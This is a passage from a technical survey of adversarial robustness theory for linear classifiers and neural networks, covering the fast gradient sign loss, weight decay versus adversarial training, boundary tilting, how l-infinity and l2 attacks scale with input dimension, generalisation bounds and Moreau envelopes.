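In the printed formula, y also multiplies the norm term. The two formulas agree for y = +1, but for y = −1 the printed one becomes log(1 + exp(w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁)), which is the loss after the perturbation that helps the model most. For a negative example with output −0.9 and the shift of 0.45 from the earlier four-weight model, the true worst-case loss is 0.49, as before, but the printed formula gives 0.23, which is lower than the loss without an attack.

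Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, traced the error to a missing label. The 2014 paper gives the sign of the gradient as −sign(w), which is correct only for positive examples. Training on the printed formula would penalise the l1 norm on positive examples and reward it on negative ones. These effects would cancel if the classes were the same size and the outputs were near zero. But the general formula for the attack includes the label, so a program that takes the gradient of each example's own loss perturbs both classes correctly.

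### A penalty inside the loss and a penalty outside it

Neural network researchers usually call a norm penalty added to the training loss "weight decay". With l1 weight decay, the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that their robust loss is similar but has the norm inside the logarithm, so the norm can stop mattering once the model is confident enough.

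Differentiating both losses with respect to a nonzero weight wⱼ makes this precise. The robust loss has the derivative

σ(ε‖w‖₁ − m) · (ε sign(wⱼ) − yxⱼ)

and the loss with weight decay has the derivative

−σ(−m) yxⱼ + λ sign(wⱼ)

In each, the sign(wⱼ) term pulls the weight towards zero. Under weight decay, the pull is λ for every example. In the robust loss, it is ε times a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the worst-case margin. The table uses ε = λ = 0.1 and ‖w‖₁ = 4.5.

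| Margin before the attack | Pull of the inner penalty | Pull of weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.039 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.061 | 0.1 |
| −3 | 0.097 | 0.1 |

So the inner penalty nearly vanishes on examples with large margins and approaches full strength on examples that the model gets badly wrong.

The same factor also multiplies the data term yxⱼ, so an example's data term and penalty both shrink toward zero as its margin grows. Under weight decay only the data term shrinks, so the penalty eventually stops the weights from growing. The robust loss doesn't limit the weights this way if some w gives every training example a positive worst-case margin. Doubling that w (and b) doubles every worst-case margin and lowers every loss, so the loss has no minimum at any finite w. If no such w exists, at least one example always has a worst-case margin of zero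 or less, and on that example the penalty keeps at least half its strength. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that in this case, when a model already underfits, adversarial training will make the underfitting worse.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" calls l1 weight decay more "worst case" than adversarial training. With λ = ε this is literally true, because the logistic loss never rises by more than its argument does, so the robust loss can't exceed the loss with weight decay. In the example with margin 0.9, the robust loss is 0.49 and the loss with weight decay is 0.79. Adding the penalty outside the logistic loss gives the exact worst-case loss for a stronger adversary, a Wasserstein adversary whose perturbations are limited only on average.

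Zuo (2018), in *Regularization Effect of Fast Gradient Sign Method and its Generalization*, analyzed the inner penalty in large samples, with ε shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. Zuo's version of the loss has the right sign for both labels. In this setting, adversarial training behaves much like an l1 penalty whose coefficient is ε times the average absolute residual. The absolute residual is the gap between the label (coded as 0 or 1) and the predicted probability, which for logistic regression equals σ(−m), the factor in the derivative when ε is small. The penalty is therefore automatically stronger for noisy data, whereas users of the ordinary lasso must adjust the coefficient by hand.

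The drawback is an extra bias. The average residual depends on the weights, so raising the margins weakens the penalty. Zuo shows that the bias disappears if the signs of the errors balance out across the inputs. This happens easily in linear regression with Gaussian noise, but is harder to achieve in logistic regression, where the errors depend on the inputs.

With more than two classes or more than one layer, l1 weight decay overstates the danger even more. A softmax classifier has one weight vector per class, and penalizing all of them amounts to assuming that the adversary can attack each output separately, although a single δ usually can't line up with every weight vector at once. In the one trial Goodfellow and colleagues report on this point, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well for maxout networks on MNIST, but an l1 weight decay coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer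 was too large and left the network stuck with over 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients let the network train but didn't improve its test error.

The first-layer penalty adds up the weights of hundreds of hidden units, so its coefficient of 0.0025 is not on the same scale as the input perturbation budget of 0.25, and the hundredfold difference between them means little. As Galloway and colleagues complain, the trial is also a single data point with few details, and the 2014 paper reports no test of weight decay on the logistic regression model itself, where the comparison would have been cleanest.

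### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accepted that linear models can be vulnerable but denied that linearity is the reason. Their simplest counterexample uses images of 100 × 100 pixels in which the left half is random noise and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 images of each class, and it learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also call the resulting image halfway between the classes.

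The closed form predicts exactly this. With weight c on each of the 5,000 right-hand pixels and a boundary halfway between the classes, every margin is 2,500c and ‖w‖₁ is 5,000c, so D = 0.5 for every image. No classifier can guarantee more than that for both classes, because two images differ by at most 1 in any pixel, so changing each by at most 0.5 per pixel can make them identical.

The example refutes one sentence of the 2014 paper: "Linear behavior in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples". This model is linear, has 10,000 inputs and is as robust as a classifier can be. The example does not contradict the paper's weaker claim that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

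Tanay and Griffin also questioned whether high dimension explains adversarial examples. When they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the change per pixel needed to fool a linear classifier on 99% of the test digits stayed about the same, because the output w·x grows with the number of pixels, as does the perturbation's effect on it.

Their own explanation is about where the boundary lies. Images of a given kind vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A boundary can tilt along a direction in which the data hardly vary without changing how it classifies them, and the tilt brings it very close to all of them. Suppose the first of two features equals the label and the second is always 0. The weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) classify every example correctly with a margin of 1. But ‖w‖₁ is 1 for the first and 11 for the second, so D falls from 1 to 0.09. The second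 boundary is tilted by 84 degrees, and no test on unchanged data would reveal it. (Tanay and Griffin measure perturbations in the l2 norm, in which the distance falls from 1 to 0.10.)

When the data vary slightly in the second direction, tilting the boundary reduces accuracy a little, often very little. In one calculation, the data are Gaussian in both directions, with a million times less variance in the tilting direction. Turning the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data.

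Tanay and Griffin measured the tilt as an angle from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. They trained support vector machines on the 3s and 7s with seven strengths of l2 regularisation. The angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and reached 83 degrees with little regularisation, where the weights looked like random noise and much smaller perturbations could change the predicted class. Test error was lowest in between, so some tilt helps accuracy, but beyond that point the model is fitting accidents of the training set.

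This bears on how well a linear model can stand in for a deep network. Tanay and Griffin note that the attack on the 2014 logistic regression model is plainly visible and roughly resembles the average 3 minus the average 7, while the attack on GoogLeNet looks like faint static. Their overfitted linear models also produced faint static. They conjecture that deep networks suffer from a non-linear version of the same overfitting, but they tested only linear models. They also found that l2 regularisation no longer prevents the tilt when the pixels are rescaled to equal variance. A model trained that way had a test error of 1.2% and a tilt of about 86 degrees.

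All of this is consistent with the dual-norm formula. Tilting is one way training can raise ‖w‖₁ without raising the margins, and the formula gives the resulting loss of robustness. The objection does show that linearity is not a *sufficient* cause of adversarial vulnerability, which also depends on the weights that training produces, and therefore on the data and the regulariser.

### Weight decay on the 3s and 7s

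Galloway and colleagues returned to the 2014 experiment and ran the missing comparison. They set a logistic regression model's starting weights to the average 3 minus the average 7 and trained it with l2 weight decay. At ε = 0.25 its error under attack was 59% instead of 99%, while its error on unchanged digits rose from 1.6% to about 4%. They then trained models from random starting weights with a larger weight decay coefficient, λ = 3.25, and others on attacked examples.

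| Training | Error on unchanged digits | Error under attack, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, from the 2014 paper | 1.6% | 99% |
| l2 weight decay, started from the class averages | about 4% | 59% |
| l2 weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| l1 weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

Raising λ to 32 cut the l1 model's error under attack to 25%.

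The 99% figure therefore depended on the weights that standard training found, and was not a fixed property of linear models on this task. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen a milder version of this effect in 2013. When they raised the weight decay coefficient of a linear softmax classifier on MNIST from 10⁻⁴ to 1, the average distortion needed to fool it rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but its test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

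Galloway and colleagues conclude that weight decay is a sounder tool than adversarial training, but their figures support this only in part. Against the l-infinity attack, adversarial training did better than either form of weight decay at the same error on unchanged digits. They base their case on other attacks. Setting a few pixels to full brightness where the weights were most extreme could reduce an adversarially trained model's accuracy to chance, while the l2 model held up reasonably well against both attacks. This is a fair warning about training for one budget. An attack on a few pixels exploits the few largest weights, and a small sum of absolute weights can still include a weight that is large relative to the margin.

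They explain the difference between the methods as scaling versus translation. Written with the distance D, the margin is ‖w‖₁D, and the robust loss becomes

log(1 + exp(−‖w‖₁(D − ε)))

Adversarial training translates every example a distance ε towards the wrong side of the boundary. Weight decay does not change the distances but limits ‖w‖₁, which sets how steeply the loss changes with distance. (This argument was written out for l2 distances, with the l1 case described as similar.) With strong weight decay, the loss is nearly linear over the range of the data, so even examples far from the boundary keep influencing the boundary. This description is accurate for fixed weights, but during training the translation also affects ‖w‖₁, because a smaller ‖w‖₁ lowers the loss on any example whose signed distance D from the boundary is less than ε.

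On this basis, Galloway and colleagues dispute the claim that the inner penalty fades. In their runs at ε = 0.25, it didn't switch off by itself, and much of the training took place in the part of the loss where the penalty acts almost like ordinary weight decay. The formula allows for this, since the penalty fades on examples with D well above ε, and the adversarially trained model still misclassified about 29% of attacked test digits, for which D was therefore at most about 0.25. They refute the hope that the penalty would fade in practice on this task at this ε, but the derivative is still correct.

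Two of their other claims don't fit the corrected loss. They warn that a large ε could teach a model to prefer wrong predictions, but such a model can't minimize the loss. Because the logistic loss is convex, any model with nonzero weights and an average margin of zero or less has an average robust loss above log 2, while setting all weights to zero gives exactly log 2. They also report that training failed at ε = 0.5 and attribute this to the model's limited capacity. At that ε, however, an adversary can make any 3 and any 7 identical, so no model of any size could have succeeded.

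### Evidence from deep networks in 2026

The linear account of deep networks has held up less well than the formula for linear models. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, write that researchers still have no consensus on why adversarial examples exist. They point out that attacks that take many small gradient steps beat the single-step sign attack, which is a difficulty for the 2014 explanation. If the loss depended on the input only through one linear function, the first step would already be optimal. The advantage of many steps suggests that the gradient changes direction within the perturbation budget.

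Newer measurements support Goodfellow and colleagues on the narrower question of pockets. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and searched around each for up to 50 perpendicular directions in which a network's decision boundary was close. They then measured the distance to the boundary in random directions between these. The boundary was generally close in those directions too, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, which is hard to reconcile with scattered pockets.

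The same study found that adversarial training moves the boundary further from the images and makes it flatter. If linearity by itself caused the vulnerability, the network with the flatter boundary should have been more vulnerable. A linear model's boundary is perfectly flat whatever its weights, yet D ranges from nearly 0 for an overfitted model to 0.5 for the black and white half-images.

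## 2014–2020: why l-infinity and l2 attacks differ in high dimensions

With the same ε, an l-infinity adversary can shift a linear model's output by ε‖w‖₁ and an l2 adversary by ε‖w‖₂. In the four-weight example, the l-infinity shift was only 1.4 times the l2 shift, but with hundreds of inputs it can be dozens of times as large. The ratio depends on how evenly the weights are spread over the inputs. It also depends on whether both adversaries get the same ε, which is a matter of convention.

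### The ratio of the two norms

For any weight vector with d entries,

‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d ‖w‖₂

Squaring ‖w‖₁ gives the squares wⱼ² plus nonnegative cross terms, so ‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁, with equality when at most one weight is nonzero. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to w and its sign pattern, whose Euclidean length is at most √d, gives ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d‖w‖₂, with equality when all the weights have the same absolute value. If k nonzero weights have the same absolute value and the rest are zero, the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is √k, so the squared ratio is a rough count of the inputs the model effectively uses.

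The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is at most √d, and independent Gaussian weights with mean zero come close to that limit. If their standard deviation is s, their average absolute value is s√(2/π), so ‖w‖₁ is about ds√(2/π) and ‖w‖₂ is about s√d. Their ratio is therefore about √(2d/π), or 0.80√d. For an MNIST digit with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, the upper limit is 28 and the Gaussian value is about 22.3.

The perturbations allowed by an l-infinity budget of ε form a box, and those allowed by an l2 budget of ε form a ball that just fits inside it. The ball touches the middle of each face, at distance ε from the centre, but the corners of the box are at distance ε√d. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the budget in the MNIST experiments described earlier, a corner is at Euclidean distance 7, which is 28 times the radius of the ball. The sign attack goes to a corner whenever no weight is zero. Its gain from the extra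 distance depends on the angle between w and that corner, which has cosine ‖w‖₁/(√d‖w‖₂). If the weights all have equal magnitude, w points at a corner. Gaussian weights are about 37 degrees from the nearest one. If only one weight is nonzero, w points at the middle of a face, and moving from there to a corner doesn't change the output.

### Random noise of the same size

Suppose each input coordinate changes by +ε or −ε, independently and at random. The average shift in the output is zero, and the variances ε²wⱼ² add up, so the standard deviation is ε‖w‖₂. The sign attack makes changes of the same size but chooses the signs so that they all push the output in the same direction, which shifts it by ε‖w‖₁. With Gaussian weights on 784 pixels, this shift is 22 standard deviations from the mean, so nobody would find the worst sign pattern by trying random ones. If an image's margin is a little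 below ε‖w‖₁, an attacker can always change its classification, even though random noise almost never will.

This is why training on random changes of ±ε hardly protected the maxout network described earlier. Goodfellow and colleagues add that such noise lowers the loss in many cases. They also trained a maxout network on noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, which reduces the standard deviation of the shift by a factor of √3. It misclassified 90.4% of the attacked digits, no better than the network trained without noise.

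Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, prove a general version for linear classifiers. They draw noise uniformly from an lp ball and ask how far they must scale it up before it changes the predicted label with some fixed small probability. They then divide that size by the smallest perturbation an attacker would need in the same norm. The result is of order

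d^(1/p) ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂, with 1/p + 1/q = 1

For l-infinity noise, this is again the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. The ratio equals 1 for a classifier that uses a single input, since the problem is then one-dimensional, and approaches √(2d/π) for a weight vector in a random direction.

For l2 noise, the factor is √d whatever the weights are, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any fixed w. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already given explicit constants for this case. If the noise is allowed at most a 1% chance of changing the label, a linear classifier can withstand noise at least 0.31√d times as long as the shortest successful l2 attack, or 8.6 times as long for 784 pixels.

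An attacker can close much of this gap even when restricted to a small subspace. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) considers an attacker who chooses the best perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. The projection of w onto that subspace has length about √(m/d)‖w‖₂, so the perturbation must be about √(d/m) times as long as it would be without the restriction. If m is 1% of d, that factor is only about ten.

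The difference between random and chosen errors also matters for the limited precision of 8-bit images, which was Goodfellow and colleagues' starting point. Franceschi and colleagues predict from their formula that image classifiers should cope well with the rounding of pixel values, which agrees with earlier observations. Rounding errors behave much like random noise and become dangerous only if an attacker picks the direction of each one.

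### Linear growth or √d

If a linear model has d inputs and its average absolute weight is m, then ‖w‖₁ is md, and the worst-case l-infinity attack of size ε shifts the output by εmd. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this in 2014 that the shift can grow linearly with d. The growth is linear only if m stays the same as d increases.

In practice m falls, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out. Before training, programmers usually give the weights of a unit random values with variance proportional to 1/d, which keeps the unit's output at the same scale however many inputs it has. With variance 1/d, the average absolute weight is √(2/(πd)) and the attack shifts the output by

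ε√(2d/π)

The shift grows as √d. If m were held fixed and the weights had random signs, the output would grow as √d, so the shift relative to the output would still grow as √d.

For networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend the first-order approximation behind the fast gradient sign method to any norm. A small perturbation within budget ε can raise the loss by up to about ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input. For an l-infinity attack, the dual norm is the l1 norm, so the effect of dimension depends on how the gradient's l1 norm changes with d.

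They answer it for untrained networks by counting paths. The gradient of an output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths between them, and each path contributes the product of the weights along it. In the usual initialisation for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, a weight has variance 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit. About half of the units are inactive, which cancels the factor of 2. In a network with d pixels, one hidden layer of h units and one output, a pixel has h paths to the output, and each contributes 1/d · 1/h to the expected squared gradient. The sum is 1/d, which does not depend on h. The same cancellation happens in deeper networks and in convolutional ones, so each coordinate of the gradient has a typical size of 1/√d and the gradient's l1 norm grows as √d, almost regardless of architecture.

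The proof doesn't apply after training, so "First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension" tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 images at their original 32 pixels per edge and enlarged to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. It trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. From the smallest size to the largest, d rises 64-fold and √d eightfold. The attacks took many small gradient steps and could change each pixel by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fifth of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The l1 norm of the gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy on unchanged images was the same at all four sizes. Stronger adversarial training slowed the growth and eventually stopped it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

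Copied pixels can harm a linear model even though they add no information. All copies of a pixel have the same value in every training image, so gradient descent changes their weights by the same amount, and the random differences between their starting weights never go away. On unaltered images only the sum of the copies' weights matters, so these differences have no effect. But they can raise ‖w‖₁, and an attacker can exploit them by giving the copies different values. An l2 penalty removes the differences, since equal weights on the copies produce the same outputs with the smallest l2 norm. That may be why Tanay and Griffin found no growth in vulnerability when they enlarged digits for a linear classifier. Adversarial training against an l-infinity attack also works against the differences, because weights of opposite sign on two copies raise ‖w‖₁ without changing the output on unaltered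 images. This fits another result of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who found that with adversarial training the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was the same at every image size, as if the networks had first shrunk the images back to 32 × 32.

On about 80,000 photographs in 12 classes, vulnerability again rose with resolution, but adversarially trained networks achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness on the full 256 × 256 images than on shrunken versions. Although the larger images gave the attacker more pixels to change, they also contained real detail, unlike images enlarged by copying pixels, and the networks could use that extra information to resist attacks.

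In these experiments, vulnerability followed the average gradient norm almost exactly across networks trained with different penalties and attacks, as the first-order rule predicts. The rule was less accurate about how much the loss would increase. On the largest images, the loss rose about twice as much as predicted, because the gradient at the original image was on average only half as large as in its surroundings.

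Others had attributed the effect of dimension to the data, arguing that if images were spread fairly evenly over a high-dimensional space, nearly all of them would lie close to the boundary of any classifier. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues objected that neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so image data grow more concentrated. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) support this objection with measurements on photographs shrunk to a series of resolutions. The region that each class occupies shrank exponentially as the dimension rose, contrary to what the theories of evenly spread data assume. Attacks with an l2 limit nevertheless became easier at higher resolution, both on standard networks and on networks built for robustness. They write that it is still an open question whether the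 cause lies in the geometry of the data or in the architecture of the networks.

### Budgets that grow with the dimension

A fixed l-infinity budget allows the same change per pixel at every resolution. A fixed l2 budget doesn't: if the perturbation is spread evenly, the change per pixel shrinks as 1/√d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore argue that a fair comparison needs budgets that depend on the norm and the dimension:

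ε_p = ε∞ d^(1/p)

For p = 2 this is ε∞√d, the distance from the center of the l-infinity box to a corner. They also give a second reason for this scaling. The average squared pixel value of a natural image hardly depends on its resolution, so the image's Euclidean length grows as √d, and an l2 budget must grow at the same rate to remain a fixed fraction of that length. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the same scale when they express an l2 perturbation as a mean squared change per pixel.

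With these budgets, the largest change an attack can make to the model's output grows at the same rate for every lp norm. If the weights have typical size 1/√d, then ‖w‖_q grows as d^(1/q − 1/2), and multiplying by d^(1/p) gives √d for every p, because 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p = 1 and Gaussian weights there is an extra factor of about √(2 log d), because the dual norm is the largest absolute weight. On this view, high dimension helps l2 attackers as much as l-infinity attackers.

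The table gives the largest shift in the output for 784 inputs. All weights are scaled so that ‖w‖₂ = 1, which separates the effect of the convention from that of the weights.

| Weights | l-infinity budget 0.25 | l2 budget 0.25 | l2 budget 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nonzero | 0.25 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 49 equal, the rest zero | 1.75 | 0.25 | 7 |
| Gaussian | 5.6 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 784 equal | 7 | 0.25 | 7 |

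The two l2 columns differ by a factor of 28 in every row only because their budgets differ. The l-infinity column also varies by a factor of 28 from top to bottom, entirely because of how the weights are spread. If both adversaries get the same ε, the l-infinity adversary is at least as strong as the l2 adversary, because the l-infinity box contains the l2 ball. Rescaling the l2 budget reverses this, because the larger ball contains the box.

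The case for rescaling is good when perturbations are spread over the whole image, but poor for sparse models. To reach the 7 in the top row, the attacker would have to change a single pixel by 7, but brightness only ranges from 0 to 1, and even a change of 1 would be clearly visible. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues say that finding a norm that reflects human perception is a project in its own right. Theorists who study the limit of large d often shrink the l-infinity ε as 1/√d instead, so that the shift stays bounded.

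In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the l1 and l2 norms of the gradient were almost exactly proportional across networks, and training against l-infinity attacks gave nearly the same results as training against l2 attacks once the budgets were rescaled. Both findings are expected if the gradients are spread over the pixels like the Gaussian weights in the table. They need not carry over to a linear model trained to use few inputs, because its ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ can be far below √d.

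### Many weak features

Without an adversary, a classifier can do best by spreading its weights. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an example where spreading the weights gives near-perfect accuracy but almost no robustness. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Another d weak features are independent Gaussians with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

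A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label. But the average of the d weak features has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, that mean is three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time. With d = 10,000, an η of 0.03 is enough.

An l-infinity adversary that can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift the average by the full 0.06, because the weights are 1/d each and so ‖w‖₁ = 1. This moves the average's mean from 0.03 to −0.03 and lowers the accuracy to 0.13%. The changes are tiny compared with each feature's standard deviation of 1, and random changes of ±0.06 would leave the accuracy at 99.86%. An l2 adversary with a budget of 0.06 could shift the average by only 0.0006, since ‖w‖₂ = 0.01, leaving the accuracy at 99.84%. To shift the average by 0.06, the l2 adversary would need a budget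 of 6, which equals the rescaled budget ε√d.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a standard error of at most a has a robust accuracy of at most 19a in this example, so a standard accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%. By shifting all the weak features by 2η, the adversary can make them look like those of the opposite class. A typical example then has a strong feature that agrees with its true label and weak features that point the other way. An ordinary example of the opposite class looks the same when its strong feature is wrong, which happens 5% of the time. A classifier with high standard accuracy must get most of those ordinary examples right, so it has to rely on the weak features over the strong one, and it therefore gets most of the shifted examples wrong.

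A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% standard and robust accuracy for any ε below 1, and adversarial training produces this classifier. Tsipras and colleagues show that, for slightly larger η, a support vector machine trained on unlimited ordinary data gets over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training still produces the 95% classifier. The mechanism is the same as with the crude loss −m in the closed-form derivation, where a weight goes to zero if the average of yxⱼ is below ε. That average is η for a weak feature and 0.9 for the strong one.

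They saw similar behaviour in linear classifiers for MNIST. Standard training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while robust training dropped pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Standard training on only the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust model, and adding more pixels raised its standard accuracy but made it less robust.

The conflict between standard and robust accuracy depends on the strong feature sometimes being wrong. If it always equalled the label, one classifier could be perfect on both measures. The conflict also depends on the perturbation budget growing relative to the weak signal. If each of the d weak features had a fixed mean η, their average would become more accurate as d increased, and an adversary with ε below η could not reverse the sign of its mean.

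### How much data robust training needs

In that example even unlimited data doesn't remove the conflict. When data are limited, the l1 norm creates another difficulty, because a model can be much more robust on its training examples than on new ones. Yin and colleagues measured this risk with Rademacher complexity, which is the highest correlation that any model in a class can achieve between its outputs and random signs assigned to the training examples, averaged over all sign patterns. If the complexity is small, with high probability every model in the class has an average loss on new data not much higher than on the training set.

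For the robust version, one replaces each model's output by its worst-case margin. Every example then contributes the extra term −ε‖w‖₁. Multiplied by the random signs and averaged over n examples, these terms add up to −ε‖w‖₁(σ₁ + … + σₙ)/n, where σᵢ is the sign of example i. The sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size. So the extra correlation is of order ε‖w‖₁/√n, and its maximum over the class depends on how large the l1 norm can get. If the constraint on the weights is ‖w‖_p ≤ W, equal weights give the largest value, W d^(1−1/p), and the extra term is at most

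εW d^(1−1/p) / √n

Yin and colleagues prove that the robust complexity is at most the standard complexity plus this term. They also prove that the robust complexity is at least as large as the standard complexity and at least a constant fraction of this term, so the dimension factor is not an artefact of a loose proof. The factor is √d under the usual constraint on ‖w‖₂ and 1 under a constraint on ‖w‖₁. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the extra term is 7W/√n with the ‖w‖₂ constraint and 0.25W/√n with the ‖w‖₁ constraint, and shrinking the first to the size of the second takes 784 times as many examples.

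However, the two cases aren't directly comparable, because the same W allows far fewer models under the l1 constraint. A classifier with 784 equal weights and ‖w‖₂ = 1 has ‖w‖₁ = 28, so W would have to be at least 28 to include it, which would bring back the factor √d. An l1 constraint reduces the amount of data needed only if some model with a small l1 norm classifies well.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to attacks in any lr norm. The adversary now subtracts ε times the dual norm of w, so the relevant quantity is how large that dual norm can be when ‖w‖_p ≤ W. It is W times max(1, d^(1−1/r−1/p)), and the extra term becomes

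εW max(1, d^(1−1/r−1/p)) / (2√n)

with a lower bound that is smaller only by a factor of √2. The 2 in the denominator appears because the weights can be set to zero whenever the sum of the signs makes the extra term negative. The dimension factors are:

| Attack | ‖w‖₁ ≤ W | ‖w‖₂ ≤ W | ‖w‖∞ ≤ W |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 1 | √d | d |
| l2 | 1 | 1 | √d |
| l1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An l2 constraint is therefore enough to remove the dimension factor for an l2 attack, but among lp constraints only l1 removes it for an l-infinity attack. Awasthi and colleagues give the condition as 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1 for an lr attack and an lp constraint, and suggest regularising with the dual norm of the attack. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) derives a similar split into a standard term and an ε term governed by the dual norm, and uses it to choose a regulariser. Under an l1 constraint,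 the standard term still grows with the dimension, but only as √(log d).

The budget convention matters here too. Yin and colleagues stress that the standard complexity has no explicit dependence on d, but under an l2 constraint it is proportional to the typical Euclidean length of the inputs, which grows as √d for images with a fixed brightness range. The adversarial term also grows as √d, so its ratio to the standard complexity is of the order of ε divided by the typical pixel value at any resolution.

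Their experiment on dimension instead holds the Euclidean length of the images fixed. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 MNIST digits at 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels, and the gap between robust training error and robust test error widened as the number of pixels rose. To make the largest version, they replaced each pixel with four copies at half the brightness, which preserves the length but makes a change of ε twice as large relative to each pixel. For a linear model with equal weights on the copies, this is the original problem with ε doubled, so the wider gap may reflect a stronger attack as much as a larger number of inputs. Their other experiment avoids this ambiguity by keeping the images at the original size. There, a larger l1 penalty consistently narrowed the gap, as the theory suggests.

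Both sets of lower bounds are about the worst model in a class. Training may well find a better one, so the bounds don't prove that every method needs more data in high dimensions.

For neural networks, choosing the right norm may not be enough to avoid dependence on the dimension d. Yin and colleagues show that limiting only the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most each layer can stretch a vector) leaves a term of order ε√(d/n) in the robust complexity, because the class includes linear models with a bounded l2 norm. Known bounds on the standard complexity of networks with suitable norm limits depend only logarithmically on d. For one hidden layer, the general upper bound of Awasthi and colleagues has a further factor of √d that no choice of p removes, and it also grows with the number of hidden units. They regard that as a shortcoming of the bound and sketch a way around it.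 *Bridging the Gap* (2024) instead uses covering numbers, which count how many models it takes to approximate a whole class, but its bound still depends on d through the size of the adversarial examples.

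## 2020: how Moreau envelopes enter the exact analysis

For Gaussian data, Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, derived the exact error of the model that adversarial training finds, which the Rademacher bounds don't give. Their result holds in the limit of many inputs and many examples. The analysis replaces a training problem with d weights by an optimisation over eight numbers. The loss and the l1 norm of the weights appear in it only through their Moreau envelopes, which are smoothed versions of the two functions. Adel Javanmard and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi did similar work at about the same time.

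### The envelopes of |x| and of the hinge loss

The Moreau envelope of a convex function f, with a parameter κ > 0, is

M_f(x; κ) = min over v of (x − v)²/(2κ) + f(v)

The proximal operator, prox_f(x; κ), is the value of v that attains this minimum. *Proximal Algorithms in Statistics and Machine Learning* (2015) describes it as a trade-off, controlled by κ, between making f small and staying near x. Choosing v = x gives the value f(x), so the envelope never lies above f. It also has the same minimisers as f. A larger κ reduces the penalty for moving away from x and so lowers the envelope, and as κ shrinks to zero the envelope rises to f, as *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) notes.

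The envelope of a convex function is smooth even where the function has a kink, a property that *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls crucial. Its slope is

M_f′(x; κ) = (x − prox_f(x; κ))/κ

If f is differentiable, setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives (x − v)/κ = f′(v). The slope of the envelope at x is therefore the slope of f at the proximal point.

For f(v) = |v|, suppose first that x is positive. Moving v down from x by a small amount saves that amount in |v|, while the squared term costs almost nothing at first. The saving stops being worthwhile once v has moved by κ. If x is smaller than κ, v reaches zero before that and stays there. The same holds with the signs reversed for negative x, so

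prox(x; κ) = x − κ if x > κ, x + κ if x < −κ, and 0 in between

Statisticians call this operation soft thresholding. Putting the result back into the definition gives the envelope,

M(x; κ) = x²/(2κ) if |x| ≤ κ, and |x| − κ/2 otherwise

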